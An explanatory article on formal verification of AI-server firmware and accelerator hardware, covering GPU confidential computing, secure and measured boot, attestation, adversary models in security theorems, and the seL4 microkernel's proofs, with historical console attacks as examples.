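# Formal verification of firmware and accelerator hardware against bounded adversaries

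## The parts of an AI server and the proofs that apply to them

Formal verification uses machine-checked mathematics to prove that a program or circuit has a stated property. Engineers precisely describe the system and what it must always or never do, then have a computer check each step of the proof that the system meets those requirements. For security properties, they also write an adversary model that lists what an attacker can control, observe and alter, and within what limits. The proof covers only attackers who stay within those limits, called bounded adversaries.

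A server that trains or runs large AI models is hard to verify formally because it contains many processors besides the obvious ones, and they run firmware (low-level software that starts and controls a device) from several manufacturers. Customers and regulators ask compute providers, the companies that rent out these servers, for assurances about what the machines do with data. A proof would give very strong assurance about the parts it covers.

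### From the accelerator circuit up to the tenant

NVIDIA's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.1* covers one model of AI server and lists separate firmware versions for the board controller, the power supplies, the drives, the network adapters and the chips that switch and refresh signals. It has another list for the tray that holds the accelerators, which in this server are graphics processing units (GPUs). Updating the main processor's tray one part at a time takes about 85 minutes.

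The lowest layer is the accelerator's own circuit: arithmetic units, memory, and the logic that controls which parts of the machine may read which addresses. NVIDIA publishes little about it. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) pieces together the H100 accelerator's design by instrumenting its driver, the only open-source component, and drawing on patents, talks and experiments. The paper describes a mode that keeps the data of a tenant (a customer who rents part of the machine) secret from the machine's operator. In this mode, a large share of the accelerator's memory, for example 90%, becomes a protected region that the host computer cannot read directly. The data there is unencrypted, so only the circuit that enforces this rule protects it, and if that circuit is wrong, the host can read the tenant's model and prompts.

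The accelerator also contains small general-purpose processors, 10 to 40 of them per NVIDIA chip according to RISC-V International's *How NVIDIA Shipped One Billion RISC-V Cores In 2024* (2025). On the H100, the Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts early and checks the firmware of the GPU System Processor (GSP), which then manages the whole accelerator. The GSP can access everything in the GPU, and a small program on it, the separation kernel, keeps the partitions of different tenants apart. An error in that kernel could expose every tenant on the chip. Another processor, SEC2, wipes memory between tenants, and the next tenant may be able to read anything it misses. Hardware copy engines encrypt whatever leaves the protected region. A faulty one could send unencrypted data across the bus, or fail to advance the counter that stops an attacker from replaying old messages.

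A root of trust is the small chip or block that checks firmware at boot and signs statements about it. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specifies an open root of trust for designers to build into data-centre processors such as CPUs and GPUs. The block holds a secret used to derive the device's identity keys. An attacker who learned the secret could impersonate the device, and a tenant might then send data to a machine that doesn't protect it. The root of trust also has to control and record debug settings, some of which let an operator read any tenant's registers. *MJOLNIR* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) notes that a flaw in the root of trust's circuit or read-only boot code stays in every chip permanently, because no update can change either one.

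The baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small, separate computer that the operator uses to manage the server remotely. NVIDIA's *About Firmware Updates* describes updating firmware through the BMC's network interface. For the tenant, the BMC is a second possible route of attack. Gu and colleagues assume an attacker who uses it to change the GPU's security settings and may also try to load altered firmware.

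The host processor sits above the board. Intel and AMD both sell processors that encrypt each protected virtual machine's memory with its own key, and an error in that mechanism exposes everything in the virtual machine, including the keys it shares with the accelerator. The hypervisor divides the host processor among virtual machines. On an ordinary server it can read all of them, so a hypervisor error can expose one tenant's memory to another. Confidential computing is designed to protect against a hostile hypervisor and removes most of this power, but the hypervisor can still refuse service and see the traffic. Gu and colleagues found that the H100's driver encrypted the commands it sent to the GSP but left their headers readable, which was sometimes enough to infer the type of command.

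The tenant's virtual machine is the top layer. It contains the NVIDIA driver, which agrees on a master key with the GSP. To send data to the accelerator after that, the driver encrypts it in private memory and copies it to a shared buffer, and the accelerator fetches and decrypts it. Errors in this layer mostly harm the tenant who runs it.

### Secure boot, measured boot and attestation

A tenant cannot directly inspect the firmware on a rented machine and has to rely on other safeguards, the first of which is secure boot. At power-on, the chip runs code from read-only memory (ROM), which uses a public key fixed in the hardware to check the manufacturer's signature on the next piece of firmware. If the signature is valid, that firmware starts and checks the piece after it. NVIDIA signs the H100's firmware. Where the board has a separate root-of-trust chip, that chip and the FSP's own ROM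 both check the FSP's firmware. The FSP checks the GSP's firmware, and the GSP checks SEC2's, though Gu and colleagues can only speculate about how the SEC2 check works. Caliptra uses two signatures, one from the vendor and one from the machine's owner. If the chip's fuses hold a fingerprint of the owner's key, the chip will not start firmware that lacks the owner's signature.

Measured boot keeps a record of what ran. Before a stage starts the next one, it computes a cryptographic hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone changes the firmware. Engineers call the fingerprint a measurement. Caliptra follows a standard called DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine), in which measurements determine the device's keys. The ROM derives a starting value from the chip's secret, call it $C_0$, and then computes

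$C_1 = \mathrm{HMAC}(C_0,\ \text{hash of first firmware},\ \text{security state})$

where HMAC is a keyed hash and the security state records such things as whether debugging is unlocked. A signing key follows from $C_1$. The first firmware mixes $C_1$ with the hash of the main firmware to get $C_2$, and passes on $C_2$ while withholding $C_1$. Altered firmware therefore ends up with a different key, and as long as the earlier values stay hidden it cannot work its way back to the genuine one. The record has a limited size: Caliptra's ROM can hold eight measurements from the surrounding chip before the main firmware runs, and if the chip exceeds that number the specification requires attestation to stay off until the next cold reset.

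Attestation conveys the record to an outside party. In *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, an attester produces evidence about itself, a verifier appraises that evidence, and a relying party acts on the result. The verifier also needs an endorsement, which vouches for the device's ability to produce accurate evidence, and reference values, which are the measurements that good firmware should give. Both usually come from the manufacturer.

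The H100 accelerator is the attester, and the verifier runs in the tenant's virtual machine. The verifier first checks a chain of five certificates that links the device's signing key to NVIDIA. It uses its own copy of the root certificate, since a corrupted driver could supply a false one, and checks with an NVIDIA service that the certificates are still valid. Then it fetches a signed report with 64 measurement records and compares them with reference values that NVIDIA publishes. If everything matches, the tenant can switch the GPU to its ready state and send data. The tenant independently runs only the comparison, since NVIDIA signs the firmware, endorses the device and supplies the reference values.

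A report that passes identifies the device, its firmware and its settings, but it doesn't show whether the firmware is secure, since a manufacturer can sign code that contains vulnerabilities. A proof about a specific firmware image could help, and the tenant can connect it to the machine if the report contains that image's hash. This connection fails at the bottom of the chain, because Birkholz and colleagues use the term "root of trust" mostly for components that generate no evidence about themselves. For those components, the tenant has only the manufacturer's endorsement.

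### Tests, specifications and proofs

Proving firmware correct requires a specification, a precise statement of what the system must do or must never do. For example, a specification for wiping accelerator memory between tenants could require that every word is zero whenever the host can read the memory. A much simplified controller for a memory of $N$ words could have three phases. In its *run* phase, a tenant uses the memory. In its *wipe* phase, the controller clears one word per step and counts the cleared words in a counter $c$. When $c$ reaches $N$, the controller enters its *open* phase, and the host can read the memory.

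A tester would fill the memory with a pattern, trigger a wipe and read the memory back. This test is useful, but it covers only one path through the machine. It would miss a fault that appears only if a second wipe command arrives when $c$ has a particular value. Testing every case is infeasible, since $N$ words of 32 bits have $2^{32N}$ possible contents even before the tester varies the timing of the commands.

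Gu and colleagues ran into this limit when they read every 4-byte position in the 16-megabyte window through which the host reaches the H100's control registers, about 4.2 million reads. With the confidential mode on, 99.78% of the positions returned zero and 1,042 returned some other value. NVIDIA has not publicly documented what those 1,042 do. A scan like this also cannot establish that a position that returned zero would do so in every other state of the chip.

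A proof gets to all states by way of an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that every step preserves. If $s$ is a state and $s'$ a state that can follow it, the engineer has to show that

$\mathrm{Start}(s) \Rightarrow I(s)$ and $I(s) \wedge \mathrm{Step}(s,s') \Rightarrow I(s')$

and that $I$ implies the specification. By induction $I$ then holds in every state the system can reach, however long it runs.

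For the wiping controller, the specification is too weak to serve as $I$. It allows a state in the *wipe* phase where $c = N$ but one word is still nonzero, because the host cannot see the memory yet. The next step from that state violates the specification. A correct controller never reaches this state, but the proof has to establish that. We can rule it out by adding a second condition to $I$, that the first $c$ words are zero during *wipe*. The proof then succeeds for each ordinary step. If a second command during a wipe can make the controller skip ahead, the proof fails at that step and shows the engineer where the bug is.

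Some evidence for the value of such proofs comes from seL4, a small operating-system kernel. Its developers report no functional defects in about 10,000 lines of verified code since they completed the main proof in 2009, but they have found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel since then. This is the project's own count, though the kernel has been in use long enough that users would probably have noticed a serious defect. The developers still test the verified code, because the proof shows that the code matches the specification, but people have to judge whether the specification is what they wanted.

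### Proof assistants, model checkers and solvers

The tools differ mostly in how much of the thinking they leave to a person.

| Tool | A person supplies | The tool returns |
|---|---|---|
| Proof assistant (Isabelle/HOL, Rocq, Lean) | A model of the system, the specification, the invariants and the steps of the proof | Acceptance, or the step that does not follow |
| Model checker | A model or the circuit's source code, the property, and assumptions about inputs | "Holds", or a run that violates the property, or no answer within the available time and memory |
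| Solver (Z3, SONOLAR) | One logical formula | Values that make it true, or the answer that none exist, or "unknown" |

An engineer using a proof assistant can prove the wiping controller correct for every $N$ at once, but has to think of the extra condition about the first $c$ words. A model checker searches the states by itself. It generally needs a fixed $N$, and a memory of realistic size has too many states for a plain search, so the engineer has to shrink the model and justify the shrinking.

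Bounded model checking is a common compromise. The tool writes out $k$ steps of the system as one formula,

$\mathrm{Start}(s_0) \wedge \mathrm{Step}(s_0,s_1) \wedge \dots \wedge \mathrm{Step}(s_{k-1},s_k) \wedge \mathrm{Bad}(s_k)$

and gives it to a solver, for each $k$ up to some limit. A solution is a complete recording of a failure, which engineers find very useful. The absence of one covers only runs up to the limit. In the example the controller needs more than $N$ steps to reach *open*, so a shorter search finds nothing wrong even if the controller forgets to clear the last word. ("Bounded" describes the length of the search in this case and has nothing to do with the adversary.)

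Large projects use both solvers and proof assistants. The seL4 developers used Isabelle/HOL to link the security properties to the C code, and an automatic combination of solvers and proof assistants to link the C code to the machine code. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* concedes that the solvers Z3 and SONOLAR give less assurance than the proof assistants. Only a small part of Isabelle/HOL must be correct for the proofs it accepts to be valid, and a separate small program can recheck those proofs.

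### From source code to silicon and binary

All of these tools work on a description of the machine, which goes through several translations before it becomes hardware. Circuit designers write RTL (register-transfer level), source code that describes registers and the logic between them, in a language such as SystemVerilog. A synthesis program turns the RTL into a gate list, which names every logic gate and its connections. Other programs then place the gates and route the wires to produce a layout, the geometry that a foundry turns into silicon. Solver-based tools can prove that a gate list computes the same thing as the RTL it came from. These proofs don't extend to the silicon itself, which engineers check by inspecting and testing the finished chips.

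Caliptra's public design covers the early part of this path. Its RTL and firmware are open, but Security Boulevard's *Open Compute Project Unveils Caliptra, a Silicon Root-of-Trust* (2022) reported that the specification leaves out foundry-specific circuit blocks, physical design countermeasures and tests after manufacture, among other things. A proof about the open RTL therefore applies to a particular chip only if the manufacturer carried out its own private steps correctly. Attestation cannot confirm this, because measured boot hashes firmware and settings but cannot hash gates.

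The path is shorter for a program. A compiler translates source code into machine code, and a linker joins the pieces into a binary. The manufacturer signs the binary and measured boot hashes it. The tenant sees that hash in the report, so a proof about the source code needs a further argument that connects it to the binary. One option is to use a compiler with its own correctness proof, such as CompCert for the language C. seL4's developers cite a study in which researchers spent about six processor-years trying to make CompCert produce wrong code, and the development version of early 2011 never did. The seL4 project instead checks the compiled binary against the C code, on the processor architectures its tool supports. NVIDIA distributes the H100's GSP firmware only as a binary, so outsiders who wanted to prove something about it could use neither option. They would have to start from the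 machine code and work out what it is meant to do.

The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for a proved property to hold in reality. For seL4, Klein (2009) listed the compiler, the assembly code, the boot code, cache management and the hardware. The binary check has since removed the need to trust the compiler and linker on supported architectures. The remaining software is about 340 lines of assembly on ARM processors and about 1,200 lines of boot code, which is short enough to review by hand.

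The hardware assumptions are harder to meet in an AI server. The seL4 proof assumes that only the processor and its memory-management unit access memory directly, or that any other device with such access behaves correctly. Accelerators, network adapters and drives all access memory directly, so the seL4 developers say the kernel's proof carries over only if the drivers for these devices are verified. Hardware that confines each device to its own region of memory can reduce the danger, but that hardware and the code that configures it then become part of the trusted computing base.

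## How an adversary is written into a theorem

Suppose the wiping controller skips ahead when a second wipe command arrives during a wipe. The proof fails unless the engineer left that command off the list of things an attacker can send, in which case it succeeds even though the controller is faulty. The list is part of the theorem, so anyone who relies on the theorem has to read it.

### The general form

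Most security theorems about systems fit one pattern:

$\forall A \in C:\ H \Rightarrow (S \parallel A) \models P$

For every adversary $A$ in the class $C$, the system $S$ running together with $A$ satisfies the property $P$, provided the assumptions $H$ hold. A proof of this statement covers every strategy that uses only moves $C$ allows, including strategies nobody has thought of yet, whereas a tester tries only a few.

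The engineer doesn't have to go through the strategies one at a time. The usual method is to write down a set $M$ of allowed moves and let the adversary make any of them at any step. The invariant $I$ then has to survive each move:

$I(s) \wedge m \in M \Rightarrow I(\mathrm{step}(s,m))$

Any strategy is a sequence of moves from $M$, and since each move preserves the invariant, the whole strategy does too. For the wiping controller, $M$ might contain "start a wipe", "write a word" and "read a word".

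Each of $C$, $S$, $P$ and $H$ limits what the theorem covers. $C$ excludes attackers who make a move that isn't on the list. A larger class gives a stronger theorem, because a proof against attackers who see outputs and timing also covers attackers who see only outputs, but not the other way around. $S$ excludes whatever the engineer didn't model. A theorem about an accelerator's separation kernel doesn't cover the board controller, and a processor model made of registers and memory doesn't cover attacks that disturb the power supply. $P$ excludes every kind of harm it doesn't describe. If $P$ requires only that the tenant's data stay secret, a controller that wipes memory forever and never gives it back still satisfies $P$.

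$H$ excludes every situation in which an assumption is false. In those situations the implication holds whatever the system does, so the theorem remains true but implies nothing about the machine's behaviour. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, distinguish environmental assumptions, which the operator can enforce, from domain hypotheses, which are outside the operator's control. For example, seL4's information-flow proof requires the operator to disable the delivery of device interrupts, so drivers have to poll their devices. One domain hypothesis is that hardware meets its specification, and row-hammer attacks show that this is often false. Proofs usually assume that only a write to a memory cell can change it, but a program can flip bits in neighbouring rows of memory by accessing some rows very rapidly.

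Murray and van Oorschot keep assumptions about the attacker, which belong to $C$ in the formula above, separate from other assumptions. One reason is moral hazard, since an engineer can make a failing proof succeed by assuming a weaker attacker.

### What can bound an adversary

A model can limit an adversary in several ways, and one theorem often combines them.

| What the model limits | Example | Usual kind of proof |
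|---|---|---|
| Inputs: calls, packets, memory requests | A tenant can make any system call in any order, but cannot touch the memory chips | An invariant that every allowed input preserves |
| Observations: outputs, timing, power use | A neighbouring tenant sees its own outputs and how long they take | A comparison of two runs with different secrets; for timing, this relies on a leakage contract, a statement of everything a processor may reveal through timing |
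| Number of faults or probes | An attacker can skip one instruction per run, or read the signals on two wires | For faults, a search through every place where one could land; for probes, a proof that no two wires together reveal the secret |
| Computing power | An attacker can run any algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the key length | A reduction to a problem that cryptographers believe is hard |
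| Money | An attacker can spend 10,000 dollars on equipment | None directly; engineers argue from prices and experiments to one of the other limits |

Cryptography needs the limit on computing power because an attacker with unlimited time could simply try every key. Let $n$ be the length of the key in bits. The theorem covers every algorithm that takes at most about $n^k$ steps for some fixed $k$, and it has the form

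$\Pr[A \text{ wins}] \le \varepsilon(n)$

where $\varepsilon(n)$ shrinks faster than $1/n^c$ for every $c$. The proof shows how to turn any attacker who breaks the scheme into an algorithm that solves the hard problem with little extra work. If no such algorithm exists, neither does the attacker. Nobody has proved that the underlying problems are hard, so their hardness is one of the assumptions in $H$. Murray and van Oorschot name CryptoVerif and EasyCrypt as proof assistants built for security proofs. A polynomial bound gives no number for a particular 128-bit key, and engineers who need one prove a concrete version, with a stated running time and a stated number of tries.

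The limits on an adversary's physical access often follow the boundary of a component. Harrison (2024) discusses circuit-board designs that treat signals inside a chip as safe from an attacker who tampers with the board, and judges this assumption reasonable for most threat models. In a theorem that uses it, the adversary can read and change any signal on the board's wiring, but none inside the chip's package.

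Money is the hardest limit to put into a theorem, and the first Xbox illustrates the difficulty. Games consoles come up often in this subject because the attacker owns the machine and can open it, as the operator of a rented server can. The Xbox sent secret boot code to its main processor over a very fast bus. According to Benadjila and Renard (2015), in *Stratégies de défense et d'attaque*, Microsoft deliberately left that bus unencrypted because the equipment needed to record its traffic was expensive at the time. Their timeline of attacks on the console includes a tap on this bus and the extraction of the boot code. Equipment prices also change while a chip is in service, so a limit in dollars can stop being true without any change to the design.

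### Safety properties and noninterference

To define $P$ precisely, we can treat a run of a system as an infinite sequence of states, and the system as the set of all its possible runs. The simplest kind of property is a set of allowed runs, and the system satisfies it if all its runs are in that set.

Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, use a standard definition of a safety property: one that rules out a "bad thing" which an observer can detect in finite time and nothing can later undo. In symbols, $P$ is a safety property if for every run $t$

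$t \notin P \Rightarrow \exists m \le t\ \ \forall t' \ge m:\ t' \notin P$

where $m$ is a finite sequence of states and $m \le t$ means that $t$ begins with $m$. If a run breaks the rule, some finite beginning of it already contains the violation, and no continuation can repair it. "The host never has access to a memory that contains a nonzero word" is a safety property of the wiping controller's *open* phase. One recording of one failure is enough to refute it, and engineers can prove it with an invariant.

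Secrecy needs a different kind of definition. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, introduced noninterference, which holds when the commands of one group of users have no effect on what another group sees. Let $w$ be any sequence of commands, let $\mathrm{purge}_G(w)$ be the same sequence without the commands from group $G$, and let $\mathrm{out}_u(w)$ be what user $u$ sees at the end. Then $G$ does not interfere with $u$ if, for every $w$,

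$\mathrm{out}_u(w) = \mathrm{out}_u(\mathrm{purge}_G(w))$

A related definition, observational determinism, varies the secrets instead of deleting commands. For every pair of runs $t$ and $t'$ it requires

$t_0 =_L t'_0 \Rightarrow t \approx_L t'$

where $L$ marks the part of the system that the attacker can observe. If two runs start out looking the same to the attacker, they have to go on looking the same, whatever secrets they contain.

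Both definitions must compare two runs. Suppose the host reads a wiped memory and finds the number 7. The controller may fill every wiped word with 7, which reveals no secret, or 7 may be the last tenant's secret. The recording is identical in both cases, and only a second run with a different secret can tell them apart. Clarkson and Schneider call conditions on whole sets of runs hyperproperties. A violation of observational determinism is a pair of runs, so a monitor that checks each run separately can't find it.

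The same difficulty affects the languages in which engineers write properties for model checkers. Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, point out that standard temporal logics can refer to only one path through a system at a time. Their logic HyperLTL lets a formula refer to several paths at once.

Engineers can also change the system instead of the logic. They combine two copies of it into one larger system and give both copies the same public inputs but different secrets. "The attacker's view of both copies is equal" is then an ordinary safety property of the larger system, and engineers can prove it with an invariant. The search is larger, since a system with $N$ states has $N^2$ pairs of states. Some properties need more than two copies. In an example from Clarkson and Schneider, a secret is split into $k$ shares and no single run may output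 more than one, but $k$ runs together could output all of them, so ruling that out takes $k$ copies.

Secrecy can also be lost between a specification and its implementation. A refinement proof shows that the specification allows every behaviour of the implementation, which preserves every property of single runs but not always secrecy. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may output 0, 1 or a secret bit. An observer learns nothing certain from the output, since either value is possible whatever the secret is. An implementation that always outputs the secret bit is a valid refinement, but it reveals the secret. Refinement does preserve observational determinism, which is a good reason to choose that property when a secrecy proof is to be carried down to the binary. The original definition of noninterference covers only deterministic machines. *Noninterference Security in Communicating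 Sequential Processes* (Noce, 2025) extends it to nondeterministic ones, with the theory checked in Isabelle.

### One check against three attackers

Suppose a boot loader accepts firmware only if it comes with the right authentication tag, a 16-byte value that depends on the firmware and a secret key. The boot loader works out the correct tag and compares it with the supplied one:

```
for i = 0 to 15:
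    if supplied[i] != correct[i]: return REJECT
return ACCEPT
```

The code that called this check halts the machine if the answer is REJECT.

The first attacker can supply any tag but sees only whether the machine accepts it. If the tag is unpredictable without the key, each failed try rules out one value, so guessing takes up to $2^{128}$ tries, or around $10^{22}$ years at a billion tries per second. Strict noninterference fails even here, because the machine's answer depends on the secret tag, and a check that hid its answer would be useless. The engineer therefore proves the weaker condition that the attacker's view is the same for any two possible correct tags that both differ from the supplied one. This holds because the attacker sees REJECT in both cases.

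The second attacker also has a clock, and for this attacker the weaker condition is false. The loop stops at the first byte where the supplied tag differs from the correct one, so it runs longer when more of the leading bytes are correct. The attacker can therefore try all 256 values of the first byte, keep the one that takes longest to fail, and move on to the next byte. This needs at most $16 \times 256 = 4{,}096$ tries, assuming the clock is precise enough to make repeat measurements unnecessary. Free60's *Timing Attack* (2007), a page on a hobbyist wiki, describes this weakness in the Xbox 360's boot loader. It gives the same maximum, an average of 2,048 tries, and a total time of a little over an hour.

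The third attacker can make the processor skip one instruction, for example by briefly disturbing its power supply. Skipping a comparison inside the loop gets past only one wrong byte. But if the attacker skips the jump to the halt routine, the firmware may start with any tag, and the tag's length no longer matters. The Xbox 360 had a similar problem. Free60's *The Xbox 360 reset glitch hack* describes a short electrical pulse that makes the comparison report no differences, and Hackaday's *A Robust Guide To The Xbox 360 Glitch Hack* (2024) describes the boot continuing after a failed hash check. Free60 adds that the console was designed to be secure against software attacks, but not to withstand timing or glitching attacks.

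The code is the same for all three attackers, so calling it "verified" has no definite meaning until someone names the adversary. A repair against one attacker may not stop another. Comparing all 16 bytes every time removes the timing difference, but *FISSC*, by Dureuil, Petiot and colleagues, examined a PIN check that already had a fixed-time loop and found two ways to bypass it with a single fault. Both attacks reversed a decision the program made after the loop. Versions that performed the important tests twice resisted all single-fault attacks in the model but could be broken with two faults.

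Even "one fault" needs a definition, because the number of faults in an attack can differ between the source code and the binary. One attack needed four faults in the C source code, one for each byte of the PIN, but only one corrupted byte in the binary. Attackers can also cause more than one fault. Schneier (2026), in *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked*, reports an attack that used two precise voltage glitches in succession, which a proof limited to a single fault would not have covered.

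### "All possible attacks"

Sherwood, Zeldovich and six co-authors (2016) claimed in a report on a US National Science Foundation workshop that formal methods can prove a system "secure against all possible attacks (up to modeling assumptions)". Murray and van Oorschot argue that the words in brackets change the claim completely. Those words limit "all possible attacks" to attacks that fit the model, by an attacker with the powers the model grants. Non-experts understand the phrase much more broadly. In February 2018, Murray and van Oorschot found that Google listed over 8,300 pages mentioning seL4 alongside terms such as "unhackable" or "bug free", although the project's FAQ explained why its proofs do not guarantee this.

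Experts also have trouble with the definitions and assumptions behind these theorems. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, told Murray and van Oorschot that he had needed about a person-week to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to give two lectures on it. Some limits on the attacker are never stated explicitly. Khakpour and colleagues proved that programs on the ARMv7 processor architecture cannot leak information to each other in certain ways. Their model includes what each instruction does to registers and memory, but not how long it takes, so the theorem assumes an attacker who cannot measure time. To discover this, a reader has to notice that timing is missing from about 7,000 lines of definitions.

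A model can also omit something its authors had no reason to include. Before January 2018, few people would have included speculative execution in a proof about caches. The Spectre attacks then showed that instructions a processor runs speculatively, before it knows whether the program needs them, can leave traces in the cache that reveal secrets. Murray and van Oorschot caution that some other exotic feature may force another addition next year.

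Defenders of formal proof mostly accept all this and reply that a list of assumptions is valuable in itself. Klein argued in 2009 that the seL4 proof took 7,500 lines of C out of consideration, so attackers and reviewers had to look at what remained. Herley and van Oorschot describe this as concentrating the remaining doubt on the assumptions. An auditor with the list can skip most of the code and check whether the operator turned the interrupts off. Chlipala (2018), in *The Surprising Security Benefits of End-to-End Formal Proofs*, goes further and suggests that formal methods could change the arms race, in which defenders have to find a new remedy for each new attack.

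Murray and other members of the seL4 team completed an information-flow proof for the kernel in November 2012. When they wrote it up, they warned that the proof might miss a processor register that the kernel never reads and fails to clear. Within a month, Anna Lyons found a channel of this kind on ARMv6, the platform for which the team had verified the kernel. The kernel left a small piece of processor state uncleared when it switched between programs, and two programs that were supposed to be isolated could conceivably use it to signal to each other. The theorem was still true, because its hardware model didn't include that state. But the warning had described the flaw almost exactly, and within months the team was using a fuller processor model to look for others.

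This is good evidence for the reply, though it required authors who wrote down the limit and a colleague who found the problem. Murray and van Oorschot doubt that this happens often, since few people outside certification laboratories have any incentive to check a proof's assumptions. Attackers do have an incentive. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One*, the console's security model depended on one core assumption, that its boot ROM would stay secure. The ROM held only about 19 KB of heavily reviewed executable code, and the attacker aimed the glitches at it. Microsoft's case for the console was not a formal proof, but it similarly concentrated the doubt in one assumption.

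It is also unclear what a proof still guarantees when one of its assumptions fails. For example, seL4's information-flow theorem assumes that device interrupts are off. If an operator leaves them on and cares only about keeping memory separate, the theorem as stated guarantees nothing. Murray and van Oorschot suspect that a weaker theorem about memory alone is implicit in it, but as of 2018 nobody had proved one, and they could not say how much work it would take.

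## The proofs of the seL4 kernel

An operating system's kernel runs in the processor's privileged mode, where it can reach all of memory and every device, so an error in it can damage anything on the machine. The systems built around mainstream kernels run to tens of millions of lines of code, and the kernels themselves contain the file systems, network code and device drivers. In a microkernel system, those parts run as ordinary programs, and the kernel only isolates programs from each other, divides processor time among them and passes messages between them.

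seL4 is a microkernel of about 10,000 to 12,000 lines. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, calls it "the assembly language of OSes", because anyone who builds a system on it has to supply even the drivers. In return, the kernel is small enough for a complete proof.

### Capabilities

A capability is an unforgeable token that refers to one object, such as a page of memory or a message channel, and determines what its holder may do with that object. seL4 keeps capabilities in the kernel's own memory, so a program can refer to the ones it holds but cannot edit or forge them. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, count six system calls, of which five require a capability and the sixth only gives up the processor.

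Suppose a board controller runs seL4 and an attacker takes over its web server. The attacker can run any code inside that program and make any system call in any order. But if the web server holds capabilities only for its own memory and for one channel to the network program, no sequence of calls will let the attacker read another program's signing keys. The attacker can still serve false web pages and send hostile messages over that channel.

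Capabilities also help with the "confused deputy" problem, in which an attacker tricks a privileged service into using its own rights on the attacker's behalf. This can happen on systems that attach a list of permitted users to each file, whereas every request on seL4 specifies the capability that authorises it.

Programs also use capabilities to control memory. When the system starts, the kernel hands all free memory to the first program as capabilities to "untyped" memory. To create a thread or a page table, a program has to give the kernel some of this memory by calling *retype*. Programs can pass on copies of their capabilities with equal or fewer rights, and can revoke those copies later.

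### From the specification to the binary

The correctness proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. The abstract specification describes in logical terms what each call does, but not how the kernel does it. The executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms. The developers wrote it as a prototype in the programming language Haskell and used a tool to translate it into Isabelle/HOL. The third description is the C code. The developers rewrote the prototype in C by hand, partly for speed and partly because the software needed to run Haskell programs is much bigger than seL4 itself. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) note in *seL4* that the translation from Haskell doesn't have to be correct, because the proof is about the translated model and the C code, not the Haskell prototype.

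To prove that one level refines the next, the engineer chooses a relation $R$ that links each concrete state $c$ to the abstract states $a$ that it represents. The concrete system's starting state must represent an abstract starting state, and every concrete step must satisfy

$R(a,c) \wedge c \to_C c' \ \Rightarrow\ \exists a':\ a \to_A a' \wedge R(a',c')$

If a code state $c$ represents a specification state $a$, and the code can go from $c$ to $c'$, the specification must allow a step from $a$ to some $a'$ that $c'$ represents. By induction, every run of the code then matches a run that the specification allows.

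Here is how this works for a much simplified *retype*. An untyped region starts at address $b$ and has $n$ bytes. The abstract state is the set $O$ of objects already in the region. A call for $k$ bytes may add any new object that lies inside the region and overlaps nothing in $O$, or it may return an error. The code has no set. It has only a number $f$, the count of bytes used so far:

```
if k > n - f: return ERROR
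new = b + f
f = f + k
return new
```

Let $R$ hold when $f \le n$ and every object in $O$ lies between $b$ and $b+f$. If the code succeeds, the new object runs from $b+f$ to $b+f+k$. It fits in the region because $k \le n-f$, and it overlaps nothing because every older object ends at or before $b+f$. The specification therefore allows this step, and $R$ holds again with the larger $f$. If the code returns an error, nothing changes, and the specification allows errors.

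The proof is easy but sensitive to small changes. If the programmer had written the check as `f + k > n`, a huge $k$ on a 32-bit processor would make the sum wrap round to a small number. The check would pass, and the new object would cover memory that belongs to someone else. The model of C in the proof also uses 32-bit arithmetic, so the proof would fail at that line. It would also fail under a stricter specification that allowed an error only when no gap in the region was big enough, because the code above can't detect the gap left when a program deletes an object in the middle. The engineers would then have to decide whether to change the code or the specification.

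In the real kernel, *retype* also updates a tree that records which capability came from which. Most of the proof work goes into invariants like $f \le n$. About 80% of the properties in the 2009 proof concerned preserving invariants. The proof must show that every kernel function preserves each invariant, since a stray write anywhere could break it.

Errors can persist in versions of seL4 that lack these proofs. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) fixed an error, present since version 4.0.0, in the kernel's records of virtual processors on x86 machines. A program could crash the whole kernel by retyping several virtual processors from one untyped region.

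The last proof step connects the C code to the compiled binary. The C standard is ambiguous in places, so even a compiler without errors might produce code that behaves differently from the C model used in the proof. seL4's checking tool compares the binary with that model, taking the meaning of each machine instruction from a formal model of the processor. This comparison is used to show that the binary refines the C code. Refinement is transitive, so if the C code also refines the specification, the binary does too.

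### Integrity, confidentiality and availability

A correct kernel can still be insecure. If the specification let every program write to every page, a correct implementation would too. The developers therefore proved security properties of the specification itself and used refinement to show that they also hold for the implementation.

Integrity means that a program can change only what its capabilities authorise it to change. If program $u$ causes a step from $s$ to $s'$, then for every object $x$

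$s(x) \ne s'(x) \Rightarrow u \text{ may write } x$

This is a condition on single steps, so refinement preserves it. Each step of the C code corresponds to an abstract step, and $R$ ties the contents of $x$ in the code to those in the specification. If a step of the C code changed $x$ without authority, the matching abstract step would too, but the developers have proved that no abstract step does. A companion theorem shows that programs can't use the kernel to gain authority beyond what the initial distribution of capabilities permits.

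Confidentiality is harder, partly because forbidding reads is not enough to keep data secret, as microkerneldude's *seL4 integrity enforcement proved for RISC-V* (2021) points out. Suppose a kernel served all programs from one shared pool of memory. One program could send a 1 by using up the pool or a 0 by leaving it alone, and another could receive the bit by checking whether a request for memory fails. seL4 has no such pool, since each program's kernel objects come from its own untyped memory.

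Refinement can also fail to preserve secrecy, as in Clarkson and Schneider's example of the secret bit. The simplified *retype* has the same weakness, because its specification doesn't fix the new object's address, so the code could choose the address based on another tenant's secret. But seL4's noninterference theorem combines with the refinement proof, so it holds for the C code. The theorem doesn't cover timing channels, which a later section discusses.

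The confidentiality theorem applies between "domains", groups of programs that take turns on the processor according to a timetable. Until recently, developers had to set this timetable when they compiled the kernel, and it could not change while the system ran. Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by the leaders of the verification work, has added a way to load different timetables while the system runs and extended the proof to cover it. A system can now give its virtual machines long turns while they start up and shorter ones afterwards.

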